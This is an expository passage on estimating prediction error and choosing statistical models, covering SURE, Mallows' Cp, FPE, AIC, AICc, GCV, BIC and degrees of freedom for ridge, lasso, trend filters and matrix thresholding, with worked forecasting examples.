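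For some distributions there is an exact replacement. An exponential family is a class of distributions in which the unknown parameter θ enters the density in a particular way. In one dimension the density of an observation u is q(u)e^(θu − g(θ)), where q does not depend on θ. The normal, gamma and Poisson distributions all have this form. For continuous data, Eldar uses the fact that the slope of e^(θu) in u is θe^(θu). She can therefore trade the unknown θ for a derivative and integrate by parts:

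E[θh(u)] = −E[h′(u)] − E[h(u)q′(u)/q(u)].

Here h(u) is the estimate of θ. The right-hand side contains only quantities the analyst can compute from the data. The expected squared error is E[h(u)²] − 2E[θh(u)] + θ², so the analyst can estimate all of it except θ², which is the same for every method. The analyst can therefore compare methods but can't estimate the risk itself.

The error is also measured in θ, which may not be what the forecaster cares about. If waiting times are exponential with mean m, then θ = −1/m, so the formula estimates the error in the arrival rate 1/m, whereas a forecaster of waiting times wants the error in m.

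Yes-or-no data are harder still. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) finds that Stein's identity for counts of successes in repeated trials does not directly yield a risk estimate. Unbiased estimation needs at least two trials for each unknown probability. To see why, let Y be a single outcome that equals 1 with probability p. Because Y takes only two values, the expectation of any function of Y is linear in p. The risk, however, involves p times the expected forecast, which contains p² unless the forecast ignores Y. Two trials solve the problem because the product of two independent outcomes has expectation p². The optimism theorem still holds for single yes-or-no outcomes, but SURE has no exact counterpart for them.

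### How far SURE can be from the truth

Even when every condition holds, SURE can be far from the actual error in a given sample. If a method repeats the data as its forecasts, SURE for risk is always σ², which is correct on average but gives no information about the error in that sample. If a method forecasts zero for every store, SURE is the average squared observation minus σ², which is negative whenever that average is below σ².

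Bellec and Zhang (2018), in *Second Order Stein*, use the same data to estimate the size of this error, measured as the expected squared difference between SURE and the actual loss. They call their estimate "SURE for SURE". The actual loss is the average squared distance between the fitted values and the true means in the sample at hand.

The derivation starts from Stein's lemma, by which Zf(Z) − f′(Z) has expectation zero. The difference between SURE and the actual loss is a many-dimensional expression of this kind, so its typical size depends on the variance. In one dimension, applying the lemma twice gives

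E[(Zf(Z) − f′(Z))²] = E[f(Z)² + f′(Z)²].

Second derivatives appear along the way and cancel. This matters because Stein's own 1981 formula for the error of SURE required the fit to be twice differentiable, which rules out soft thresholding. On the scale of averages, the estimate of the squared error is

(1/n²) [4σ² Σ (yᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)² + 4σ⁴T − 2nσ⁴],

where T is the sum of (∂μ̂ᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂μ̂ⱼ/∂yᵢ) over all pairs i and j. For soft thresholding, T is again the number of survivors.

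The ten stores give (21.6 + 12 − 20)/100 = 0.136, and the square root of this, 0.37, is SURE's typical error. SURE's risk estimate is 0.14, so the typical error is more than twice the estimate. Bellec and Zhang warn against trusting SURE when its typical error is much larger than its value. With 1,000 stores in the same proportions, the estimated risk would still be 0.14, but the typical error would be about 0.04.

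SURE for SURE is also an estimate, and it needs a large sample to be reliable. For soft thresholding, their results bound its mean squared relative error by 16/n. For ten stores the bound is 1.6, which is too large to be useful. With 1,600 observations it is 0.01, so the root-mean-square relative error is at most 10%.

### When the noise level is unknown

Both versions of SURE need σ². Suppose the retailer believes the noise variance is 1.5 when it is 1. The estimated prediction error for t = 1 rises from 1.14 to 1.44, while the estimated risk falls from 0.14 to −0.06. The mistake can also change the ranking of methods, because the penalty is proportional to D, so overstating the variance favours methods with few degrees of freedom and understating it does the opposite.

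An unbiased estimate of σ² from independent data would leave SURE unbiased. If the variance estimate and the slopes come from the same data, they may be correlated, and the expectation of their product need not equal the correct penalty. Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026), in *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation*, face a similar difficulty in estimating the risk of a covariance matrix estimate, because their Stein correction contains the matrix they are trying to estimate. They substitute the sample covariance matrix, so their risk estimate is unbiased only in the large-sample limit.

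Some methods are more sensitive than others to a wrong variance. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) uses SURE to choose the length of a linear filter that estimates the rate of change of a noisy signal. When the assumed noise variance was wrong by a factor of four, performance deteriorated by only 9%.

Neural networks trained to minimise SURE can be much more sensitive to errors in the assumed noise level. Tachella, Davies and Jacques (2024), in *UNSURE*, reconstructed magnetic resonance images from measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.03. They scored the results in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. A network trained on clean images scored 36.6. One trained with SURE, assuming a standard deviation of 0.05, scored 28.1. Training on the assumption of no noise gave 34.3, so in this experiment correcting for too much noise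 was worse than not correcting for it.

Their own method, UNSURE, does not require the noise level. It minimises the training error over fits whose expected divergence is zero. The penalty 2σ²D/n then has expectation zero for any σ², so the training error is an unbiased estimate of the prediction error. In the same experiment, UNSURE scored 35.7.

Tachella and colleagues derive a formula for how much the restriction on the fit raises the risk. Let r be the lowest achievable risk as a fraction of σ². The best fit with zero expected divergence has risk σ²r/(1 − r) instead of σ²r. If r is 0.1, the risk is 11% above the minimum, and if r is 0.5, it is twice the minimum. The method fails if the true values are independent normal draws around zero, because it cannot separate their variance from that of the noise. It then returns zero for every observation. Photographs and medical scans have enough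 structure to avoid this, but a set of sales figures may not. The theory also assumes an unlimited supply of noisy images, whereas a forecaster often has a single series.

A second version of UNSURE allows for correlated noise with an unknown covariance matrix. On photographs with correlated noise it scored 28.7 decibels, about one decibel below SURE with the true covariance matrix. The analyst still has to specify how far the correlation extends. Allowing for too wide a range reduced the score to 27.4, and allowing for no correlation reduced it to 23.6. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026), a survey, describes a general trade-off between expressivity and robustness, in which a method that assumes less about the noise has to restrict the fit more.

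Monroy, Bacca and Tachella (2026), in *Learning to Recorrupt*, also drop the assumption that the analyst knows the type of noise. They add artificial noise to each noisy image and train one network to recover the image. A second network, trained against the first, learns to generate the artificial noise. The method handles Laplace, other heavy-tailed and spatially correlated noise, and it performed best on these among methods that assume no knowledge of the noise distribution. However, it requires training two competing networks, and its link to the true error is weaker than SURE's because it depends on whether the second network can produce noise that closely resembles the real noise. The method also trains a new model, so it does not give a forecaster a risk estimate for one already fitted.

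## Mallows' Cp and its relatives FPE, AIC and GCV

Least squares with fixed predictors is the easiest case for a covariance penalty, because its degrees of freedom are the number of coefficients and only the noise variance is left to estimate. Write k for the number of coefficients in a candidate model and RSS for its residual sum of squares, which is n times the training error. The optimism over all n observations adds up to 2kσ², so

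RSS + 2kσ²

is an unbiased estimate of the total squared error on n new outcomes. Replacing σ² with an estimate s² turns this into Mallows' Cp. Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2020), in *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs*, derive it from the covariances in this way. Mallows reached it by comparing expected sums of squares.

### Wrong models and non-normal noise

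The optimism theorem requires neither normal noise nor a correct model, and the same is true of the penalty in Cp. Let B be the sum of squared distances between the true means and the closest values that the model's predictors can produce. If the model omits nothing that matters, B is zero. Then

E[RSS] = (n − k)σ² + B

E[total squared error on new outcomes] = (n + k)σ² + B.

The expected error on new outcomes exceeds the expected RSS by 2kσ² for any B. With n = 100, k = 4, σ² = 1 and B = 20, the expected RSS is 116 and the expected error on new outcomes is 124. Omitting a useful predictor raises the RSS and therefore Cp, without any change in the penalty.

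What Cp does need is an s² with expectation σ², which the candidate model cannot supply if it is wrong.

### One example on three scales

Suppose a courier company has 100 weeks of parcel volumes and four regressions to choose from, with 2, 4, 8 and 12 coefficients. Each regression contains all the predictors of the smaller ones. The company knows the values of the predictors, such as holidays and planned prices, in advance. The residual sums of squares are 110, 97, 92 and 88, and the largest model gives s² = 88/(100 − 12) = 1.

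The same criterion, Cp, appears on three scales. Tian and colleagues use the sum above, and Rosset and Tibshirani divide it by n to estimate prediction error per observation. Mallows divided the sum by s² and subtracted n to estimate the total risk in units of the noise variance. *A Robust and Diagnostic Information Criterion for Selecting Regression Models* (Atkinson and Riani, 2008) uses Mallows' scale.

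| Coefficients, k | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 110 | 97 | 92 | 88 |
| RSS + 2ks² | 114 | 105 | 108 | 112 |
| RSS/n + 2ks²/n | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| RSS/s² − n + 2k | 14 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

The model with four coefficients has the lowest value on every scale. The ranking has to be the same because n and s² are the same for all four models.

Mallows' scale has the advantage that Cp can be compared with k. The expected value of Cp is approximately k + B/σ², so Cp − k estimates the squared bias in units of σ². For the four models, the estimates are 12, 1, 0 and 0. The smallest regression clearly leaves something out. The one with four coefficients may leave out a little, but its estimated squared bias is only 1, whereas the four extra coefficients in the next model add 4 to the variance of the fit.

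The largest model's Cp is 12 by construction, because its RSS divided by s² is always n − 12. It would be 12 even if the model omitted the most important predictor, so it can't be used to judge whether the model is adequate.

### Where the noise variance comes from

Let v be whatever value the company uses for the noise variance. The four totals are then 110 + 4v, 97 + 8v, 92 + 16v and 88 + 24v, and the lowest one depends on v:

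| Assumed variance, v | Model with the lowest total |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 12 coefficients |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 8 coefficients |
| 0.625 to 3.25 | 4 coefficients |
| Above 3.25 | 2 coefficients |

The choice of four coefficients survives any overestimate up to a factor of three, but not an underestimate by half.

Mallows' usual recipe computes s² = RSS/(n − K) from the largest model, which has K coefficients. This estimate is unbiased if the largest model contains the true means. Using the same data for s² and the RSS does not change the expectation of RSS + 2ks², because k is a constant.

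The recipe can overestimate or underestimate the noise variance. If even the largest model omits a seasonal pattern, the pattern ends up in the residuals and s² is too high. If the company built its largest model by searching through hundreds of predictors for the ones that fitted best, s² is too low.

A large K also leaves few observations for estimating the variance. With normal noise, the standard error of s² is √(2/(n − K)) times σ², which is 15% of σ² in the example but would be 63% with only five degrees of freedom. Tian and colleagues ran simulations with 40 or 1,000 observations and one fewer predictor than observations, and found that criteria using the full model's variance estimate overfitted badly. In that setting s² has a single degree of freedom, so it falls below a tenth of the true variance about a quarter of the time.

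Few degrees of freedom also distort the comparison of Cp with k. An unbiased s² does not make 1/s² unbiased, and Mallows' scale divides by s². Under normal noise, the formula that Atkinson and Riani give for the distribution of Cp implies that a model without bias has

E[Cp] = k + 2(K − k)/(n − K − 2).

For k = 4 and K = 12, the expected Cp is 4.2 with 100 observations and 6.7 with 20, so an unbiased model would tend to look biased in the shorter series. Gilmour (1996), in *The Interpretation of Mallows's Cp-statistic*, proposed an adjusted version whose expectation is exactly k.

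### FPE

Akaike's final prediction error (FPE) needs no variance from a larger model. If a candidate has no bias, its expected training error is σ²(1 − k/n) and its prediction error is σ²(1 + k/n). The ratio of the two does not contain σ², so the training error can simply be scaled up by it:

FPE = (RSS/n) × (1 + k/n)/(1 − k/n) = (RSS/n) × (n + k)/(n − k).

Putting the candidate model's own variance estimate, RSS/(n − k), into Cp gives Akaike's final prediction error (FPE). Akaike wrote the formula for an autoregression with M past values and a constant, so k = M + 1. In that setting the result holds approximately for long series.

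In the example, FPE is 1.145, 1.051, 1.080 and 1.120 for the four models. The last two values equal Cp per observation because RSS/(n − k) is 1 for both models. The smallest model's own variance estimate is 110/98 = 1.12, so its penalty is slightly larger than under Cp.

That difference is typical. The variance estimate from a biased model includes the bias and has expectation σ² + B/(n − k), so FPE overstates the prediction error by 2kB/(n(n − k)) on average. With B = 12 for the smallest model, the overstatement is only 0.005. It is also fairly harmless for choosing a model, since it penalizes models that have left something out.

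The choice of variance estimate matters more to someone who wants the prediction error itself. Efron simulated 20 small data sets and estimated the prediction error of a straight line using three variance estimates. The mean squared error of these estimates of prediction error was 0.54 when the variance came from the line itself and 0.35 when it came from a quadratic, which was large enough to contain the true means. A fifth-degree polynomial, larger than necessary, did just as well at 0.33. Twenty data sets are not many, but the result supports choosing a variance model that is too big over one that is too small, provided that enough degrees of freedom remain.

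### AIC

Akaike later replaced squared error with the likelihood, the probability density that a fitted model assigns to the data. The criterion in Akaike (1974), *A New Look at the Statistical Model Identification*, is minus twice the logarithm of the maximised likelihood, plus twice the number of estimated parameters. A regression with normal errors has k coefficients and a variance to estimate, and its maximised log-likelihood depends on the data only through RSS/n. Without the constants that all models share,

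AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2(k + 1).

If the variance is known, or if every candidate model uses the same s², the logarithm disappears and the likelihood term in AIC becomes RSS/s². Atkinson and Riani show that AIC then differs from Mallows' version of Cp only by a constant, so the two select the same model. They can disagree only when the variance is estimated separately for each candidate.

### GCV and AICc

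Generalized cross-validation (GCV) came from work on smoothing curves. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from a fit to all the others. In least squares there is a shortcut, because the error for observation i equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the weight of the observation in its own fitted value. These weights add up to k. GCV replaces each of them with their average, k/n:

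GCV = (RSS/n)/(1 − k/n)².

Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, used GCV to decide how far to shrink regression coefficients. Li, in *From Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimates to the Method of Generalized Cross Validation*, derived it from Stein's estimate. Despite its name, GCV behaves like a covariance penalty, and Efron counts it as nearly a member of the Cp family. GCV equals FPE divided by 1 − (k/n)², so it is always a little higher, and the gap widens as models grow. This makes GCV slightly too pessimistic for predictions at the old predictor values, though the extra penalty is closer to what random predictors require.

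AICc corrects AIC for small samples. Hurvich and Tsai derived it in 1989 for regressions and autoregressions in which the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. For regression, the derivation is another optimism calculation, with minus twice the log-likelihood as the measure of error. With σ̂² = RSS/n, this measure is n ln σ̂² + n on the data used to fit the model, apart from a constant. On new data, the second term, n, is replaced by the total squared error on the new outcomes divided by σ̂².

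If the model is correct and the noise is normal, the coefficients and σ̂² are independent, so the expectation of this ratio is a product. The squared error contributes (n + k)σ², and 1/σ̂² contributes n/((n − k − 2)σ²). The optimism is therefore

n(n + k)/(n − k − 2) − n = 2(k + 1) × n/(n − k − 2),

which is AIC's penalty times a factor that approaches 1 in long series. Thus

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2(k + 1) × n/(n − k − 2).

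With 20 observations and eight coefficients, AIC's penalty is 18 and the exact penalty is 36. The exact penalty requires stronger assumptions than Cp does, because the noise must be normal and the candidate model must contain the true model. *Correcting the corrected AIC* notes that the derivation also assumes the same predictor values in the old and new samples, which writers do not always emphasise.

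### When the criteria agree

Dividing AIC or AICc by n and taking the exponential preserves the ranking of models and puts both criteria in the same form as FPE and GCV, a training error multiplied by a factor. Let r = k/n. The factors below omit constants and, for AICc, assume a large n.

| Criterion | Factor | Expansion | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPE | (1 + r)/(1 − r) | 1 + 2r + 2r² + … | 1.105 | 1.500 | 3.00 |
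| AIC | e^(2r) | 1 + 2r + 2r² + … | 1.105 | 1.492 | 2.72 |
| GCV | 1/(1 − r)² | 1 + 2r + 3r² + … | 1.108 | 1.563 | 4.00 |
| AICc | e^(2r/(1 − r)) | 1 + 2r + 4r² + … | 1.111 | 1.649 | 7.39 |

The shared term 2r is the covariance penalty, with the training error in place of σ². For a model without bias, RSS/n is close to (1 − r)s², so dividing Cp by the training error gives the same factor as FPE. Akaike used FPE to choose models for three real series of 511 to 524 observations, and the longest model chosen used 15 past values and a constant. With 16 coefficients and 511 observations, the FPE and AIC factors are both 1.0646.

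Because these criteria nearly agree, Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, can treat Mallows' criterion, FPE and AIC as approximately unbiased estimates of the same quantity, the squared error of a forecast one period ahead when the errors have constant variance. Forecasts more than one period ahead need a different penalty.

The criteria diverge when k is a large share of n. If every added predictor is useless, the training error falls roughly in proportion to 1 − r, where r = k/n. Multiplying by AIC's factor gives (1 − r)e^(2r), which rises until r = 1/2 and then falls towards zero. Once a model has more than half as many coefficients as observations, further useless predictors therefore improve AIC on average. The same calculation gives 1 + r for FPE, which is the correct value, and a rising curve for GCV and AICc.

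FPE and GCV can be correct on average and still vary widely from sample to sample. At r = 0.5, GCV is four times the training error, so its variance is 16 times that of a Cp with known σ². Rosset and Tibshirani attribute this increase to not knowing the noise variance. In an extreme case with 40 observations, 39 coefficients and normal noise, GCV is 40 times an RSS with one degree of freedom. It falls below σ² about one time in eight, although the true prediction error is nearly 2σ².

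In the simulations by Tian and colleagues, AICc predicted better than Cp, FPE and GCV, and GCV sometimes overfitted drastically even with 1,000 observations. The differences between the criteria were much smaller when the models compared had few parameters relative to n. AICc's advantage must come from its faster-growing factor, because a logarithm cannot change which model has the lowest value. Tian and colleagues instead suggest, when discussing a close relative of GCV, that AICc is more stable because it takes the logarithm of the RSS.

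### BIC

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978, looks like AIC with a heavier penalty:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n.

BIC is meant to identify the model that generated the data, not to estimate prediction error. With 100 observations, ln n is 4.6, so its penalty is 2.3 times the optimism, and the ratio grows without limit as the series gets longer. The property that justifies BIC is called consistency. Tian and colleagues state that, under some conditions, if the true model is among the candidates, the probability of selecting it approaches one as n grows.

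Cp and AIC do not have this property. Adding one predictor changes Mallows' Cp by 2 − t², where t is the predictor's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, so Cp selects the larger model whenever t² exceeds 2. For a useless predictor, this happens about 16% of the time, however long the series. BIC requires t² to exceed roughly ln n, which happens for a useless predictor 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% with 10,000.

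The drawback for a forecaster is that BIC more often drops predictors with weak but real effects. Including a predictor lowers the risk if its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of its estimate. If the coefficient is 1.5 standard errors and n = 100, Cp would keep this useful predictor 54% of the time, and BIC only 26%.

BIC's heavier penalty does not reliably prevent overfitting in very large models. Repeating the calculation for useless predictors gives (1 − r)nʳ, which starts to fall at r = 1 − 1/ln n, or 0.73 with 40 observations. Tian and colleagues found that BIC often chose the model with all the predictors when there were nearly as many predictors as observations.

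For the courier company, all the criteria agree:

| Coefficients, k | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPE | 1.145 | 1.051 | 1.080 | 1.120 |
| GCV | 1.145 | 1.053 | 1.087 | 1.136 |
| AIC | 15.5 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| AICc | 15.8 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.4 |
| BIC | 18.7 | 15.4 | 28.5 | 42.5 |

A small change in RSS would end the agreement. If the model with four coefficients had an RSS of 101 instead of 97, Cp, FPE, GCV and AIC would all select eight coefficients and BIC would select two. AICc would still select four, by a margin of 0.03.

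### Mallows' warning

Mallows designed Cp to be plotted against k for many models, so that the analyst could look for patterns. He did not recommend choosing the model with the lowest value as the best. He wrote that the method "cannot be expected to provide a single 'best' equation" when the data are too weak to support one.

Part of his reason was sampling noise. Adding q useless predictors raises Cp by q on average, with a variance of about 2q. The company's Cp rises from 5 to 8 when the model grows from four coefficients to eight. If the four extra predictors were useless, the expected rise would be 4 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and Cp would fall in about one sample in ten. Mallows hoped such figures would "give pause" to people who attach meaning to differences of a few units, or even fractions of a unit. Others had computed Cp for 58 models of a published data set with ten predictors,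 and he found that 39 of these models were compatible with a joint confidence region for the coefficients.

He also calculated how well the rule of minimising Cp would forecast. He assumed uncorrelated predictors and a large sample, so that the rule keeps exactly the predictors with t² above 2. It beats fitting all the predictors only if many true coefficients are within about 0.78 standard errors of zero. In the worst case, where every true coefficient is 1.88 standard errors from zero, its risk is 165% of the full regression's. The conventional 5% significance test is worse, at up to 246%. Mallows (1995) later gave a formula for estimating the risk of the minimum-Cp rule.

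According to Mallows, choosing the model with the lowest Cp works badly in exactly those cases where many models have nearly the same Cp. The Cp plot shows these near-ties, but an analyst who looks only at the minimum misses them. The lowest of several unbiased estimates is also too low on average. Gilmour recommends testing whether the model with the lowest Cp is better than a simpler one.

Removing a few observations can change which model has the lowest Cp, and Atkinson and Riani write that "the mechanical use of Cp is to be avoided". They analysed 80 daily measurements of ozone in California, with a time trend and eight weather variables as predictors. The model with the lowest Cp had seven coefficients. Two of these had t-values of −1.64 and 1.71, which exceed the threshold of √2 in absolute value but would not pass a conventional significance test. Without two outlying days, a model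 with six coefficients had the lowest Cp, by a clearer margin, although it had been only the third best of its size on the full data.

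## Computing the penalty when there are no parameters to count

A trend filter has one smoothing setting and a fitted value for every period, so neither 1 nor n is a sensible count of its parameters. The covariance definition of degrees of freedom still applies to it. For any linear smoother, a method whose fitted values are a fixed matrix S times the observations, the argument for least squares carries over with S in place of H, and

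df = S₁₁ + S₂₂ + … + Sₙₙ = tr(S).

The noise need not be normal, but the analyst must choose S without looking at the observations. Boosting, which builds a forecast by repeatedly fitting small models to the remaining residuals, breaks this rule. Its fit is a matrix times the observations, but the matrix itself depends partly on the observations. Hastie (2008), in a comment on *Boosting Algorithms*, found in two examples that the trace of the final matrix was far below the true degrees of freedom.

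### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the residual sum of squares plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Its matrix is S = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. Let d₁, …, dₚ be the eigenvalues of XᵀX, each of which measures how much the predictors vary along one particular combination of them. Ridge multiplies the least-squares fit along combination j by dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ), and the trace adds up these factors:

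df = Σ dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ).

With four predictors and eigenvalues of 100, 25, 4 and 1, the factors are as follows.

| Eigenvalue | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 25 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Degrees of freedom | 4 | 3.25 | 2.52 | 1.48 | 0.75 |

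All four coefficients stay in the model throughout, but at λ = 25 the method has a smaller penalty than a regression with two coefficients.

An analyst planning a study has no eigenvalues yet. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) suggests using the degrees of freedom for uncorrelated predictors, which have a closed form when n and p are large. For 101 observations, 50 standardised predictors and λ = 50, the formula gives 29.3 degrees of freedom, compared with 33.3 if all 50 eigenvalues were equal to their average of 100. The figure is lower because sample eigenvalues vary even when the predictors are truly uncorrelated, and this variation reduces the degrees of freedom.

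### The Hodrick–Prescott filter

Economists use the Hodrick–Prescott filter to separate a trend from a series. It picks trend values τ₁, …, τₙ to minimise

Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ (τₜ₊₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₋₁)².

The second sum penalizes changes in the trend's slope. Let D be the matrix that turns a trend into its n − 2 changes of slope. The solution is τ̂ = (I + λDᵀD)⁻¹y, which is a linear smoother, and

df = Σ 1/(1 + λdⱼ),

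where the dⱼ are now the eigenvalues of DᵀD. Two of them are zero, because a straight line has no changes of slope. The degrees of freedom therefore fall from n at λ = 0 towards 2 as λ grows, and 2 is the count for a fitted straight line. For 100 quarters and λ = 1,600, the customary value for quarterly data, the filter has about 6.6 degrees of freedom.

The weight of an observation in its own trend value is 0.056 in the middle of the sample and 0.20 for the last observation. The trend therefore follows the noise most closely at the end of the series, where a forecast starts.

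The trace also assumes uncorrelated noise, which macroeconomic series seldom have. *Unbiased Estimation of Structured Prediction Error* shows that the penalty for a linear smoother with correlated noise simplifies to 2tr(SC)/n, where C is again the covariance matrix of the noise. If the correlations start at 0.5 and halve with each further period, as in the earlier example, the covariance between an observation in the middle of a long series and its trend value is 2.9 times as large as the simple trace implies.

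### The lasso

The lasso replaces ridge's squared coefficients with absolute values, minimising the residual sum of squares plus λ Σ|βⱼ|. This sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and which ones depends on the data, so the lasso is not a linear smoother. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the “Degrees of Freedom” of the Lasso*, proved that the number of nonzero coefficients is still an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom. The penalty needs no extra term for the search that selects those coefficients, although one would expect it to.

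Their proof looks at what happens when the observations change slightly. Almost everywhere, the set of selected predictors and the signs of their coefficients stay the same. Within such a region the fitted values are

μ̂ = Hy − constant,

where H is the projection matrix for the selected predictors alone. The divergence is the trace of H, which is the number of selected predictors. The fit is also continuous in the data, because a predictor enters with a coefficient of zero and grows from there. Stein's lemma therefore applies with no extra terms for jumps.

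A small example shows how shrinkage offsets the degrees of freedom added by searching for the best predictor. Suppose two useless predictors are uncorrelated and scaled so that their least-squares coefficients z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables when σ² = 1. Keeping only the coefficient that is larger in absolute value uses E[max(z₁², z₂²)] = 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 degrees of freedom for a single coefficient. If the lasso penalty is instead lowered until the second predictor is about to enter, the lasso shrinks the larger coefficient by the absolute value of the smaller one. This reduces the covariance by E|z₁z₂| = 2/π ≈ 0.64, leaving exactly 1 degree of freedom.

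The theorem assumes that λ is fixed in advance, but in this example it depends on the data. Zou and colleagues found that when the analyst instead stops at the last lasso model with k predictors, the degrees of freedom are exactly k for some sets of predictors and approximately k for others. The theorem also requires fixed predictors and independent normal noise with a common variance. The original proof required linearly independent predictors too, but Vaiter, Deledalle and colleagues (2016), in *The degrees of freedom of partly smooth regularizers*, credit later work with removing that condition, which allows more predictors than observations.

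Many analysts use the lasso to select predictors and then refit them by least squares. Refitting undoes the shrinkage, so the number of selected predictors underestimates the degrees of freedom.

Zou and colleagues use this count in Cp to choose λ. The selected set changes only at certain values of λ. Between these values, the count is constant and the training error rises with λ, so the minimum of Cp must be at one of them, and the analyst has only a short list of models to compare. On a diabetes data set with 64 candidate predictors, Cp selected 15 and BIC selected 11.

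The fused lasso penalizes differences between neighbouring values, so the fitted series consists of flat stretches, each using one degree of freedom. A sales history fitted with five level shifts uses six. When a penalty keeps or drops predictors in groups, the number of nonzero coefficients no longer gives the degrees of freedom. Suppose a forecaster treats three uncorrelated seasonal predictors of unit length as one group, with least-squares coefficients whose combined length is 4, and the group lasso shortens this to 3. The divergence is 3 − 2 × 1/4 = 2.5, although all three coefficients are nonzero. *Degrees of Freedom in Penalized Regression* (2025) works out such derivatives for adaptive penalties.

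### Tables of data

A retailer with monthly sales for many stores might assume that a few shared patterns explain most of the table. Singular value thresholding estimates them by subtracting λ from each singular value and dropping the patterns whose strength is below λ. Candès, Sing-Long and Trzasko (2012), in *Unbiased Risk Estimates for Singular Value Thresholding and Spectral Estimators*, derived its divergence. For an m × n table with distinct singular values sᵢ, and with (x)₊ meaning x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, it is

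(number of sᵢ above λ) + |m − n| Σ (1 − λ/sᵢ)₊ + 2 Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − λ)₊/(sᵢ² − sⱼ²),

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j.

Suppose a 3 × 2 table has singular values 10 and 2, and λ = 3. One pattern survives, and the divergence is 1 + 0.70 + 1.46 = 3.16. A single pattern in such a table has four free parameters, so shrinkage has again brought the divergence below the parameter count. If the retailer kept the pattern at full strength, the slopes would add up to 4.08, and even that would be too low on average. Mazumder and Weng (2020), in *Computing the degrees of freedom of rank-regularized estimators and cousins*, show that dropping patterns without shrinking the rest adds a term for the jump, which depends on how likely a singular value is to fall at the threshold.

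This estimate works well on large tables. In simulations with four 200 × 500 tables, Candès and colleagues computed SURE from a single noisy table, and it stayed close to the average loss over 50 tables at all four noise levels.

### More regularization, more degrees of freedom

For ridge regression, increasing λ always reduces the degrees of freedom. Kaufman and Rosset (2018), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, prove the same for every nested family of symmetric linear smoothers, including the Hodrick–Prescott filter. They also show that the result can fail for other methods.

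Their simplest counterexample has two observations. The first, y₁, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the second is always 2. One method chooses the point closest to (y₁, 2) in the disk of radius 1 around the origin. A more restricted method chooses the closest point on the disk's horizontal diameter.

The restricted method sets the first fitted value to y₁, so the covariance is the variance of y₁, or 1/3. The freer method's fit lies at the top of the disk, where the first fitted value is y₁/√(y₁² + 4), roughly half of y₁, and the covariance is 0.156. Because n = 2, these covariances equal the optimisms. The restriction therefore raises the optimism from 0.156 to 0.333, and also raises the training error from 0.59 to 2.

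The example is artificial, but Kaufman and Rosset found the same pattern for the lasso in a simulated regression with three predictors and 1,001 observations, where degrees of freedom were higher at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.1. This can happen because reducing the penalty sometimes removes a predictor from the model. A forecaster can discard any setting with both higher training error and more degrees of freedom than another, since its expected prediction error must be higher.

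### Perturbing the data

Nobody has a formula for the divergence of a large forecasting system with its own rules for cleaning data and choosing models. If the forecaster can rerun the system, simulation can take the place of algebra. The oldest approach adds a little noise to the data and measures how far the fitted values follow it:

1. Draw artificial normal noise with variance ασ² for each observation, and add it to the data.
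2. Rerun the method on the perturbed data.
3. Multiply each artificial noise term by the new fitted value for the same observation.
4. Repeat B times, average the products, add them up over the observations and divide by ασ².

The result estimates the degrees of freedom. The forecaster multiplies it by 2σ²/n and adds the product to the training error of the original fit. Oliveira and colleagues trace the idea to Breiman in 1992 and Ye in 1998. Engineers reinvented it in 2008 as Monte Carlo SURE, apparently unaware of the earlier work.

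For a linear smoother the estimate is right on average for any α. For other methods it averages the slopes over a neighbourhood of the data, and α sets the size of the neighbourhood. The ten stores from the soft-thresholding example, where the exact divergence is 3, show the effect. With unlimited repetitions the estimates would be:

| Noise scale α | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated degrees of freedom | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

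A small α makes the estimate more accurate on average but noisier, because the simulation variance is roughly proportional to 1/(Bα). With 100 repetitions and α = 0.01, the estimated penalty for the stores would be about 0.64, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Subtracting the original fitted value from the new one in step 3 doesn't change the expectation, and it removes most of this noise if the method is smooth.

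Breiman and Ye advised against a small α and preferred values above 0.5, whereas the engineers let α go to zero to recover SURE. Neither choice is safe for a method with jumps. A tiny perturbation rarely pushes an observation across a threshold, so the estimate misses what the jump adds to the penalty, just as SURE does. With a large α, it is unclear what the estimate converges to.

### The parametric bootstrap

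Efron proposed simulating whole new data sets from an assumed model:

1. Choose a set of means to treat as true, usually the fitted values of a model more flexible than the one under assessment.
2. Simulate B data sets by adding noise with variance σ² to these means.
3. Rerun the method on each one, and compute the covariance between each simulated observation and its fitted value across the B data sets.
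4. Add 2/n times the sum of the covariances to the original training error.

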